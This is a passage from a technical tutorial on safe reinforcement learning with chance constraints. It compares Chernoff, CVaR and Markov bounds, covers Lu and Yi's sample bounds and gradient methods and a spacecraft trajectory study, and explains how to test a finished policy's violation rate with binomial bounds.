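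Once the limit rises above $L^*$, Hoeffding's inequality no longer proves that the policy is safe, and the evidence for its safety comes from simulation. The initial guarantee also fails if the agents share a source of randomness. For example, an unexpected cold spell makes many heaters switch on together, whatever their policies. Agents that can occasionally communicate can correct for such events by replanning. De Nijs and Stuckey (2020), in *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, replan only when the risk of a violation becomes too high, and report that this takes less computation and achieves a higher value than naive replanning.

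### Does the exponential restore dynamic programming?

The Chernoff bound seems to offer a way around the running total, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, credit Howard and Matheson (1972) with introducing MDPs that have an exponential objective of this kind. For a fixed $\theta$, backward induction on the original states finds the smallest possible expected exponential:

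$$W_h(s)=\min_a\;e^{\theta c_h(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{h+1}(s'),\qquad W_{H+1}(s)=1.$$

The costs so far multiply every possible continuation by the same positive number, so they do not affect which action is best.

This gives a fast test for feasibility. If $\sum_s\mu(s)W_1(s)\le\delta e^{\theta B}$ for some $\theta$, the policy from the recursion satisfies the chance constraint. The test needs no table of totals, even when the costs have many digits. If it fails for every $\theta$, a feasible policy may still exist. Deciding feasibility exactly is PSPACE-complete, so we should expect some such gap.

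The saving generally disappears when we maximise expected reward subject to a limit on the expected exponential of the total cost. In a two-step example, the first step offers no choice, costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and always leads to the same state. In the second step, a risky action gives reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action gives neither. With $e^\theta=2$, requiring $\mathbb{E}[2^C]\le3$ for the total cost $C$ guarantees that $C$ reaches 3 with probability at most 3/8.

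| Policy for the second step | $\mathbb{E}[2^C]$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| always safe | 2.5 | 0 |
| risky only after a first cost of 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| risky only after a first cost of 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| risky with probability 0.2, whatever the first cost | 3 | 0.2 |
| always risky | 5 | 1 |

Minimising the expected exponential alone requires no memory, because the safe action is best after either first cost. But the best policy within the limit takes the risky action only after a first cost of 0. A policy that ignores the running total can take the risky action with probability at most 0.2 and earns less than half as much as the best policy.

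A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ shows the reason. After a running total of $C_h$, the decision-maker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{future reward}]-\lambda\,e^{\theta C_h}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta\,\cdot\,\text{future cost}}\big].$$

The factor $e^{\theta C_h}$ no longer multiplies the whole objective, so it changes the balance between reward and cost. In the example, the same risky action raises the expected exponential four times as much after a first cost of 2 as after a first cost of 0. But once the state includes the running total, a linear program can handle the original chance constraint exactly, so the Chernoff bound is unnecessary.

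### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share $\delta$ of runs. Bäuerle and Ott use the name "average value at risk" and the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(C-z)_+$ is the excess of the cost over a threshold $z$, or 0 if there is none. The best threshold is the value at risk, the level that separates the worst share $\delta$ of runs from the rest. As Geng and Xie point out, a chance constraint is itself a limit on value at risk.

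Requiring $\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C)\le B$ implies the chance constraint, because if more than a fraction $\delta$ of runs exceeded the budget, every run in the worst fraction $\delta$ would exceed it, and so would their average. The converse is false. A policy that costs 100 in 4% of runs and nothing otherwise satisfies the chance constraint with $B=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, but its CVaR is 80.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, place CVaR and the Chernoff bound in a common family. Let $\psi$ be a non-negative, non-decreasing convex function with $\psi(0)=1$ and $\psi(y)>1$ for $y>0$. Then, for any scale $t>0$,

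$$\Pr(C>B)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\psi\Big(\frac{C-B}{t}\Big)\Big].$$

Setting $\psi(y)=e^y$ and $t=1/\theta$ gives the Chernoff bound, while $\psi(y)=(1+y)_+$ and $t=B-z$ give CVaR. For non-negative costs, fixing $t=B$ in the second case gives Markov's inequality, so the constraint from Markov's inequality is the CVaR constraint with the threshold $z$ fixed at 0.

CVaR is the least conservative of the family. A convex function lies above its tangent, so a function $\psi$ with slope $a>0$ at zero is never below $(1+ay)_+$. This is the CVaR function up to scale, and the scale is a free parameter. For the policy with 100 independent steps, the CVaR is 9.92. Because costs are whole numbers, a CVaR below 10 certifies a budget of 9, the same as the exact calculation. When 10% of runs are bad, the CVaR is 53.98 and certifies 53, compared with 55 for the Chernoff bound and 50 for the exact calculation.

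### Convex in the cost, concave in its distribution

Nemirovski and Shapiro study a single decision under random disturbances, where the cost is convex in the decision for every outcome of the disturbances. CVaR is convex in this setting. If two plans face the same disturbances, a plan whose cost in every run is the average of their costs has a CVaR no higher than the average of their CVaRs.

Randomising between two policies is a different operation, because it averages the distributions and not the costs. The formula for CVaR is a minimum of expressions that are each linear in the distribution, and such a minimum is concave. A mixture of two policies that satisfy the CVaR limit can therefore break it. Take $\delta=0.05$ and a budget of 10:

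| Policy | Total cost | Violation probability | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 20 in 2.5% of runs, otherwise 0 | 2.5% | 10 |
| A or B, by a fair coin before the start | 20 in 1.25% of runs, 10 in 50%, otherwise 0 | 1.25% | 12.5 |

The chance constraint allows the mixture, since the violation probability is linear in the distribution. For an MDP with history-dependent policies, replacing the chance constraint with a CVaR limit can thus turn a convex feasible set into a non-convex one. Convexity returns if the threshold is fixed, because

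$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)_+\big]\le\delta\,(B-z)$$

is an ordinary limit on an expectation. With non-negative whole-number costs and a whole-number budget, the best threshold is a whole number between 0 and $B$, so solving a linear program for each of these thresholds and keeping the best result gives the optimum.

### CVaR also needs the running total

The amount by which the total cost exceeds a threshold depends on the whole run. If the expected excess over 2 must be zero in the two-step process, the risky action is acceptable after a first cost of 0 but not after a first cost of 2. A policy that uses the running total earns 0.5, while one that doesn't can never take the risky action, so it earns nothing.

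Bäuerle and Ott minimise the CVaR of the total discounted cost. They add the remaining threshold to the state and update it as Sauté RL updates the remaining budget. Without discounting, the smallest expected excess from state $s$ with remaining threshold $z$ is

$$G_h(s,z)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,G_{h+1}\big(s',\,z-c_h(s,a)\big),\qquad G_{H+1}(s,z)=(-z)_+.$$

An outer search then finds the best starting threshold. An optimal policy provably requires no information about the past beyond the current state and remaining threshold.

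One of their examples shows why the current state alone is a poor basis for choosing an action. The first action costs nothing and leads with equal probability to a state that will cost 1 at the next step or back to the starting state, where the next choice is between a cost of 0 and a cost of 0.5. The aim is to minimise the average cost in the worst half of runs. The runs that will cost 1 already make up that half, so either choice in the other runs is optimal for the whole problem. If the process instead began at this choice with the same objective, only the cost of 0 would be optimal. The remaining threshold distinguishes the two situations.

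Nemirovski and Shapiro report a similar difficulty for single decisions. The expected exponential of a sum of independent disturbances is a product with one factor per disturbance, but it is unclear how to compute the expected excess efficiently, even when each disturbance has a simple distribution.

For a finite MDP, a CVaR limit is thus harder to compute with than the chance constraint it replaces. Both require tracking the running total cost, but the chance constraint takes one linear program, while CVaR may take one for each threshold. The advantage of CVaR is that it also limits the size of overruns. In a one-decision example, Bäuerle and Ott compare an action that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability and one that always costs 0.5. At $\delta=0.5$ and a budget of 1, the chance constraint allows both actions. Their CVaRs are 2 and 0.5, respectively, so a CVaR limit of 1 allows only the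 second.

The inequality with a fixed threshold is also useful for learning methods that penalise the expected excess, such as the one by Moghimi and Ávila Pires. Setting the threshold below the budget lets the designer choose $\delta$, which their constraint does not allow. For a budget of 25 and $\delta=0.05$, the designer could set the threshold at 15 and limit the expected excess over it to $0.05\cdot10=0.5$. The total cost then exceeds 25 in at most 5% of runs, provided the learned policy meets this limit.

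## Learning a policy from samples and checking its violation rate

The methods so far assume known transition probabilities. When these are unknown, the decision-maker must estimate them from data or learn a policy directly from simulated runs. Sampling error can then make an unsafe policy look safe, and a search over many policies tends to pick ones that look safer in the data than they are.

### Two separate difficulties

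Computing a policy can be hard even when estimating its risk from data is easy, and vice versa. The knapsack problem is NP-hard even when written as a decision process with no randomness, but a decision-maker who knows that nothing is random can learn the whole model by observing each action once. In contrast, a single choice between a safe action and a risky one requires almost no computation, but it can require many samples if the risky action's unknown probability of violating the constraint is close to the limit. Distinguishing a violation probability of 5% from one of 5.1%, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case, takes about 500,000 samples.

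So the hardness results don't establish how much data is necessary. However, the obvious way to use data, which is to estimate each candidate policy's violation probability separately and allow for the chance that any of these estimates is wrong, scales badly. In one of Lu and Yi's experiments, a deterministic policy could choose among five actions for every combination of 176 states, 198 budget values and 48 time steps, so the number of such policies has more than a million digits.

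### One table for every policy

Lu and Yi estimate the transition probabilities once and use the estimates to derive a cautious bound for any policy, so they don't need to test each policy separately. Because discounted costs continue indefinitely, they count costs only up to a step $H$, after which the remainder is negligible, and subtract that remainder from the budget. They also round the budget down and each cost up, so rounding never understates a policy's risk.

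For a policy $\pi$ that uses the state $s$, the rounded remaining budget $b$ and the time $h$, let $q_h(s,b)$ be the probability of running out of budget by step $H$. With known transition probabilities, the backward recursion for cost budgets would fill in this table exactly. Since they are unknown, Lu and Yi draw $n$ next states for each state and action and keep every distribution that is plausible given these samples. At each step of the recursion, they then replace the average over next states by its worst case over this set $\mathcal C_{s,a}$:

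$$\bar q_h(s,b)=\max_{p\in\mathcal C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bar q_{h+1}(s',b').$$

Here $a$ is the action that $\pi$ chooses and $b'$ is the budget left after taking it. At step $H$ the entry is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. If the true probabilities lie in all the sets, backward induction shows that $\bar q$ is never below $q$, so a policy whose pessimistic violation probability is at most $\delta$ is safe. This holds for all policies at once, including one chosen after seeing the data, because the sets depend only on the states and actions of the original process. The decision-maker also reuses the same samples at every time step and budget value, so a finer budget grid requires more computation but no more data.

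A distribution $p$ is plausible if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\ln\frac{\hat p(s')}{p(s')}$ is at most a radius $\kappa$, where $\hat p$ denotes the observed frequencies. This order of the two distributions allows a next state that has never appeared in the data to have a probability of up to $1-e^{-\kappa}$. In the experiment with 176 states, this limit is 3% after 1,000 samples and 0.7% after 5,000.

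### How many samples are enough

Small errors in the transition probabilities accumulate over a run. If the error at each step is $r$, adding up these errors bounds the error in the violation probability by $Hr$. Lu and Yi get a better bound from the KL divergence, which adds up to at most $H\kappa$ over the run. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then changes by at most $\sqrt{H\kappa/2}$. Because $\kappa$ shrinks roughly as $1/n$, this bound is of order $\sqrt{H/n}$, compared with $H/\sqrt n$ for the simple bound.

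With $S$ states, $A$ actions and discount factor $\gamma$, the total number of samples that suffices is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$SA\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward and $\rho$ is a safety margin. With high probability, the returned policy satisfies the original constraint. Its reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy whose violation probability, after rounding, is at most $\delta-\rho$. The first term is the same as for learning an ordinary discounted MDP. The second comes from certifying safety and quadruples when $\rho$ is halved. For $\gamma=0.95$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=0.01$, the terms are 800,000 and 200,000 per state and action.

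Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can do much better in the worst case. In their hard example for the safety term, the learner must find the one safe action among $A$ in each state. The safe action fails with a probability of about $1/L$ per step, where $L\approx1/(1-\gamma)$, and the others fail with a probability that is higher by an amount proportional to $\rho/L$. Telling two small probabilities apart takes a number of samples proportional to the probability divided by the squared difference, so each action needs on the order of $L/\rho^2$ samples.

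For the upper bound, Lu and Yi assume that each action can lead to only a small, fixed number of next states, that policies are deterministic, and that a planning oracle can find the best policy among those that pass the pessimistic test. The result shows that learning with chance constraints need not require much more data than learning in ordinary MDPs, but it does not make the planning problem easier to solve.

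### Two experiments with a small set of policies

The planner's task is easy in the experiments because Lu and Yi list a few hundred candidate policies and test them all. The synthetic problem has eight decision states in a row. In each state, a safe action earns 0.45 and leads to a bad state with probability 0.2%, while a risky action earns 0.72 to 0.87 and leads there with probability 1.4% to 4%. Reaching the bad state by step 13 counts as a violation.

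The other problem concerns a battery in a small electricity network, the IEEE 14-bus test system. The state is the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand. Rewards measure the operating benefit, and costs measure how far power lines are overloaded. The baseline for both problems is the expected-cost limit from Markov's inequality, with the same plausible models.

| | Synthetic problem | Battery |
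|---|---|---|
| Candidate policies | 256 | 145 |
| Allowed violation probability | 13% | 15% |
| Samples per state and action at which every trial returned a policy: certified method | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| The same for the expected-cost baseline | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Average return with the most samples: certified method | 4.400 | 4.464 |
| The same for the baseline | 3.908 | 4.455 |
| Best feasible deterministic candidate | 4.404 | 4.464 |

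In the synthetic problem, the baseline loses 11% of the best return however much data it has, because Markov's inequality is conservative. Every policy the certified method returned in that problem met the true limit. In the battery problem, the baseline loses only 0.2%, so the certified method's main benefit is that it needs less data. The certified method returned nothing with 1,000 samples or fewer. From 2,000 to 3,500 samples, it chose a cautious policy with a return of 4.452, and from 5,000 samples on, it chose the best feasible candidate in all 60 trials.

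The proof requires far more samples than these results suggest are necessary. With the margin of 0.0035 used in the battery experiment, it would require about 10 billion samples for each state and action.

### Policy gradients from whole trajectories

Policy-gradient methods describe the policy by adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and improve them in small steps, without needing a model or a list of policies. Each step requires the gradients of the reward and of the violation probability. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) describe their work as the first to give explicit gradient expressions for the probability of staying in a safe set.

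Such a gradient can be estimated because the parameters affect only the choice of actions. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. When we differentiate its logarithm, the transition probabilities drop out, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta v=\mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1_{\text{viol}}(\tau)\sum_h\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h,m_h)\Big],$$

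where $m_h$ is whatever the policy remembers, such as a flag or the remaining budget. The learner runs the policy, keeps the runs with a violation, and averages the sum over all runs. The indicator can depend on the whole run in any way, so there is no need to split it into steps.

The formula gives the correct derivative in the earlier two-step example, where a violation occurs if both actions are risky. A run with two risky actions contributes $1/p_1$ to the derivative with respect to $p_1$, and every other run contributes 0. The average is $p_1p_2/p_1=p_2$, which is the derivative of $p_1p_2$.

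It also shows why rare violations make the estimate noisy. If both probabilities equal $p$, the violation probability is $v=p^2$, and the standard deviation of one run's contribution is about $1/\sqrt v$ times its mean. For $v=0.1\%$, estimating a single gradient with a standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 runs, 99.9% of which contribute nothing.

Chen and colleagues show that a learner can use these gradients to handle probabilistic constraints in a continuous navigation problem, and note that other policy-based algorithms can use the gradients too. They return to the subject in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Lu and Yi group that paper with work whose guarantees typically concern approximations, long-run convergence or local stationarity, and do not certify the learned policy from a finite number of runs.

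Lu and Yi's own gradient method reduces the noise by reusing the previous gradient. At most steps, it estimates only the change in the gradient, which takes fewer runs because the policy has barely moved. Every 20th step, it estimates the whole gradient afresh. Like other gradient methods, it may end at a KKT point far from the best policy, as in the two-step example.

Training a randomised policy with 168 million trajectories raised the return on the synthetic problem from 4.17 to 4.36, with a true violation probability of 12.8%. The trained policy earns 3% less than the best randomised policy found by a numerical search from many starting points (4.51), and slightly less than the best deterministic candidate (4.40).

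The final policy exceeded the training target of a 12.3% violation probability. This is normal for a quadratic penalty of fixed strength, which allows a small overrun whenever it raises the reward enough. The policy still met the true limit of 13% because Lu and Yi had set the target below it.

### Tossing a coin between two actions

Shen and colleagues also train their coin-tossing policies from samples. In each state, the learner adjusts the two actions and the probability of choosing the first. Most learned policies for continuous actions instead choose an action near a single centre, which can reduce the reward they achieve. Suppose driving at speed $x$ between 0 and 1 gives a reward of $x^2$ and causes a violation with probability $x$. If the violation probability is limited to 10%, the best fixed speed is 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.01. A policy that chooses speed 1 with probability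 0.1 and speed 0 otherwise gives an average reward of 0.1, ten times as much with the same violation probability.

To train the policy, they replace the safety requirement for the next $T$ steps with a conservative limit on expected cumulative cost. They then adapt constrained policy optimisation, an existing algorithm for such limits. They report that the two-action policies improve the performance of existing algorithms under the same safety limits on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Meeting the conservative limit in training does not show how much of the allowed risk a policy uses, so the user still has to measure its violation rate.

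### Penalising an empirical quantile

A violation indicator does not distinguish a small violation from a large one. Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) use a quantile to get a more gradual signal in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They simulate 512 versions of a spacecraft's flight under the same policy and sort them by how far each exceeds a limit. For an allowed violation rate of 5%, they take the 487th value in ascending order. If it is positive, more than 5% of the flights break the limit, and the penalty grows with the value. The method works with any source of randomness that a computer can simulate.

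A conventional optimiser first computes a route for the flight, ignoring uncertainty, and the learned policy then adds a correction and a rule for responding to deviations. Training used proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method, and took about 10 hours.

For a transfer from Earth to Mars, the learned policy can be compared with an earlier method by Marmo and colleagues, which handles uncertainty analytically. The quantity to minimize is the total change in velocity, which determines fuel use. In 100,000 fresh simulations, 95% of flights with the learned policy needed at most 12.66 km/s, compared with 13.40 km/s for the earlier method, a reduction of 5.5%. Every flight with the learned policy reached the region around Mars where the planet's gravity dominates, although the constraint allowed 5% to miss it. When starting errors followed a uniform distribution, 95%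 of flights needed at most 13.08 km/s, and every flight still arrived.

In a second test, a rocket landing, average propellant use was 0.6% higher than for the route without uncertainty. At each step, the engine's thrust stayed within its limit in at least 95% of runs. In both tests, the thrust limits apply to each step separately, so they do not bound the share of flights that violate a limit at one or more steps.

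A sample of 512 is also too small to establish a violation rate of 5%, because a policy with a true rate of 6% would still pass the quantile test about one time in six. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are empirical, so the larger set of fresh simulations is essential to the method.

### Checking a finished policy

However someone found a policy, they can check it by running it. The check requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities:

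1. Fix the policy, the number of runs $n$ and the confidence level before looking at any test result.
2. Generate $n$ new, independent trajectories. For a mixed policy, draw the initial coin toss again for each one.
3. Count the trajectories that violate the requirement, each at most once, and call the number $k$.
4. Compute the upper bound $u$ and accept the policy if $u\le\delta$.

For a confidence level of 95%, the exact binomial bound $u$ is the violation probability at which $k$ or fewer violations would occur in only 5% of tests:

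$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom ni u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

With no violations, this becomes $(1-u)^n=0.05$. To support a rate below 0.1%, we need $0.999^n\le0.05$, and therefore

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx2{,}994.2,$$

so 2,995 runs without a violation are enough. For a limit of 5%, 59 runs are enough.

This is the smallest possible test, and a good policy can fail it. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of seeing no violation in 2,995 runs is only 22%. A test with about 10,500 runs can allow five violations and still support the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, and the same policy passes it 57% of the time. A policy whose rate is exactly at the limit passes either test at most 5% of the time. The designer should therefore train for a rate below the limit and choose a test large enough that a policy with that lower rate is likely to pass.

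Hoeffding's inequality also gives a valid bound, but it is a poor choice for rare violations because it needs about 1.5 million runs to support a rate below 0.1%, even when no violations occur. Lu and Yi used it to check a policy from their gradient method. They observed violations in 12.62% of 602,267 fresh runs and added a margin of 0.175 percentage points, which gave a bound of 12.79%, within the 13% limit. At this violation rate, an exact binomial bound achieves the same margin with about 97,000 runs.

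### Repeated selection and changed conditions

The bound is valid only for a single policy chosen without using the test runs. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies that all have a violation rate of exactly 0.1%, using 2,995 new runs for each. Each policy has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the designer then deploys a policy that showed none, the 95% confidence no longer holds. Tuning a policy repeatedly against the same runs is worse, because the policy can overfit to the accidents in those runs. Adding runs until the bound falls below the limit also makes the bound invalid.

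If the number of candidates is fixed in advance, the designer can divide the 5% error among them. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25% and needs 5,989 runs without a violation, only twice as many as before. Alternatively, the designer can choose a policy using one set of runs and test it once on another. Lu and Yi's algorithm does this and returns "unresolved" if the policy fails. A designer who then retrains and tests again needs to count the new test as a further attempt, even with new runs.

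No number of runs protects against a change in the environment. The bound applies to the distribution that produced the test runs, including their starting states and disturbances. Chaudhary and colleagues show the effect by increasing the random disturbances in the Mars transfer without retraining the policy:

| Disturbances relative to the standard test | Cost not exceeded in 95% of flights | Flights that reach Mars | All limits met |
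|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.66 km/s | 100% | yes |
| 15 | 12.65 km/s | 100% | yes |
| 29.7 | 12.64 km/s | 100% | no |
| 48.9 | 12.60 km/s | 94.9% | no |
| 60 | 12.57 km/s | 61.4% | no |

In the standard test, 100,000 successful flights support a failure rate below 0.003%. When disturbances are 60 times as large, 38.6% of flights fail. The limit on the spread of final positions and speeds is broken first, well before any flight misses Mars. Only tests under changed conditions could show that this policy tolerates large changes.

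Lu and Yi's pessimistic table does not solve this problem either. It covers all models that are plausible given the samples, but the true model can later change to one outside that set. The test runs must also be independent, because a hundred runs with the same simulated storm provide little more evidence about storms than one run.

### Signs of failure

Many learning algorithms adjust a penalty up and down, so successive policies alternate between being too safe and too risky. Cordiano and colleagues point out that some earlier work establishes feasibility only on average over these iterations, or only for a mixture of policies. The last policy may then violate the limit by a wide margin. Lu and Yi's guarantee for their gradient method also applies to an iteration drawn at random, which is why they test the policy they drew.

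Averaging over runs can hide violations in the same way. In the rocket landing, the requirement to stay within a cone above the landing site applies only to the average position of the simulated rockets. If half are too far to the left and half too far to the right, the average position can meet the requirement even though every rocket is outside the cone. The remedy is to count violations in each run of the exact policy that will be used.

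Other policies are feasible only on the discretised model, so the test runs need to use the original dynamics. Lu and Yi round costs and budgets cautiously, but discretisation error remains because their battery model also rounds the charge to the nearest tenth of capacity, which can overstate or understate the charge.

A measured violation rate far below $\delta$ is safe but may mean lost reward. In the Mars transfer, no flight missed the planet, although the constraint allowed 5% to miss. With disturbances 15 times as large, all limits still held and fuel use was almost the same. The policy may be using fuel for accuracy that the constraints do not require. Before loosening a limit, the designer should find out which constraint is binding, because another one may explain the low rate. A policy trained with the looser limit then needs a new test.

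Finally, the reward may come mainly from runs that violate the constraint. The designer can detect this by averaging the reward separately over safe and violating runs, and by recording how much of it the policy earns after the first violation. In the two-step example with a budget of 0, the optimal policy earns all of its reward in the 10% of runs that violate. In Lu and Yi's synthetic problem, a policy cannot gain reward by violating the constraint, because the bad state gives no reward and ends the run. Falling costs can be a similar warning. As the disturbances in the Mars transfer grow, fuel use decreases slightly while more flights fail, so a designer who looked only at fuel would see an improvement.
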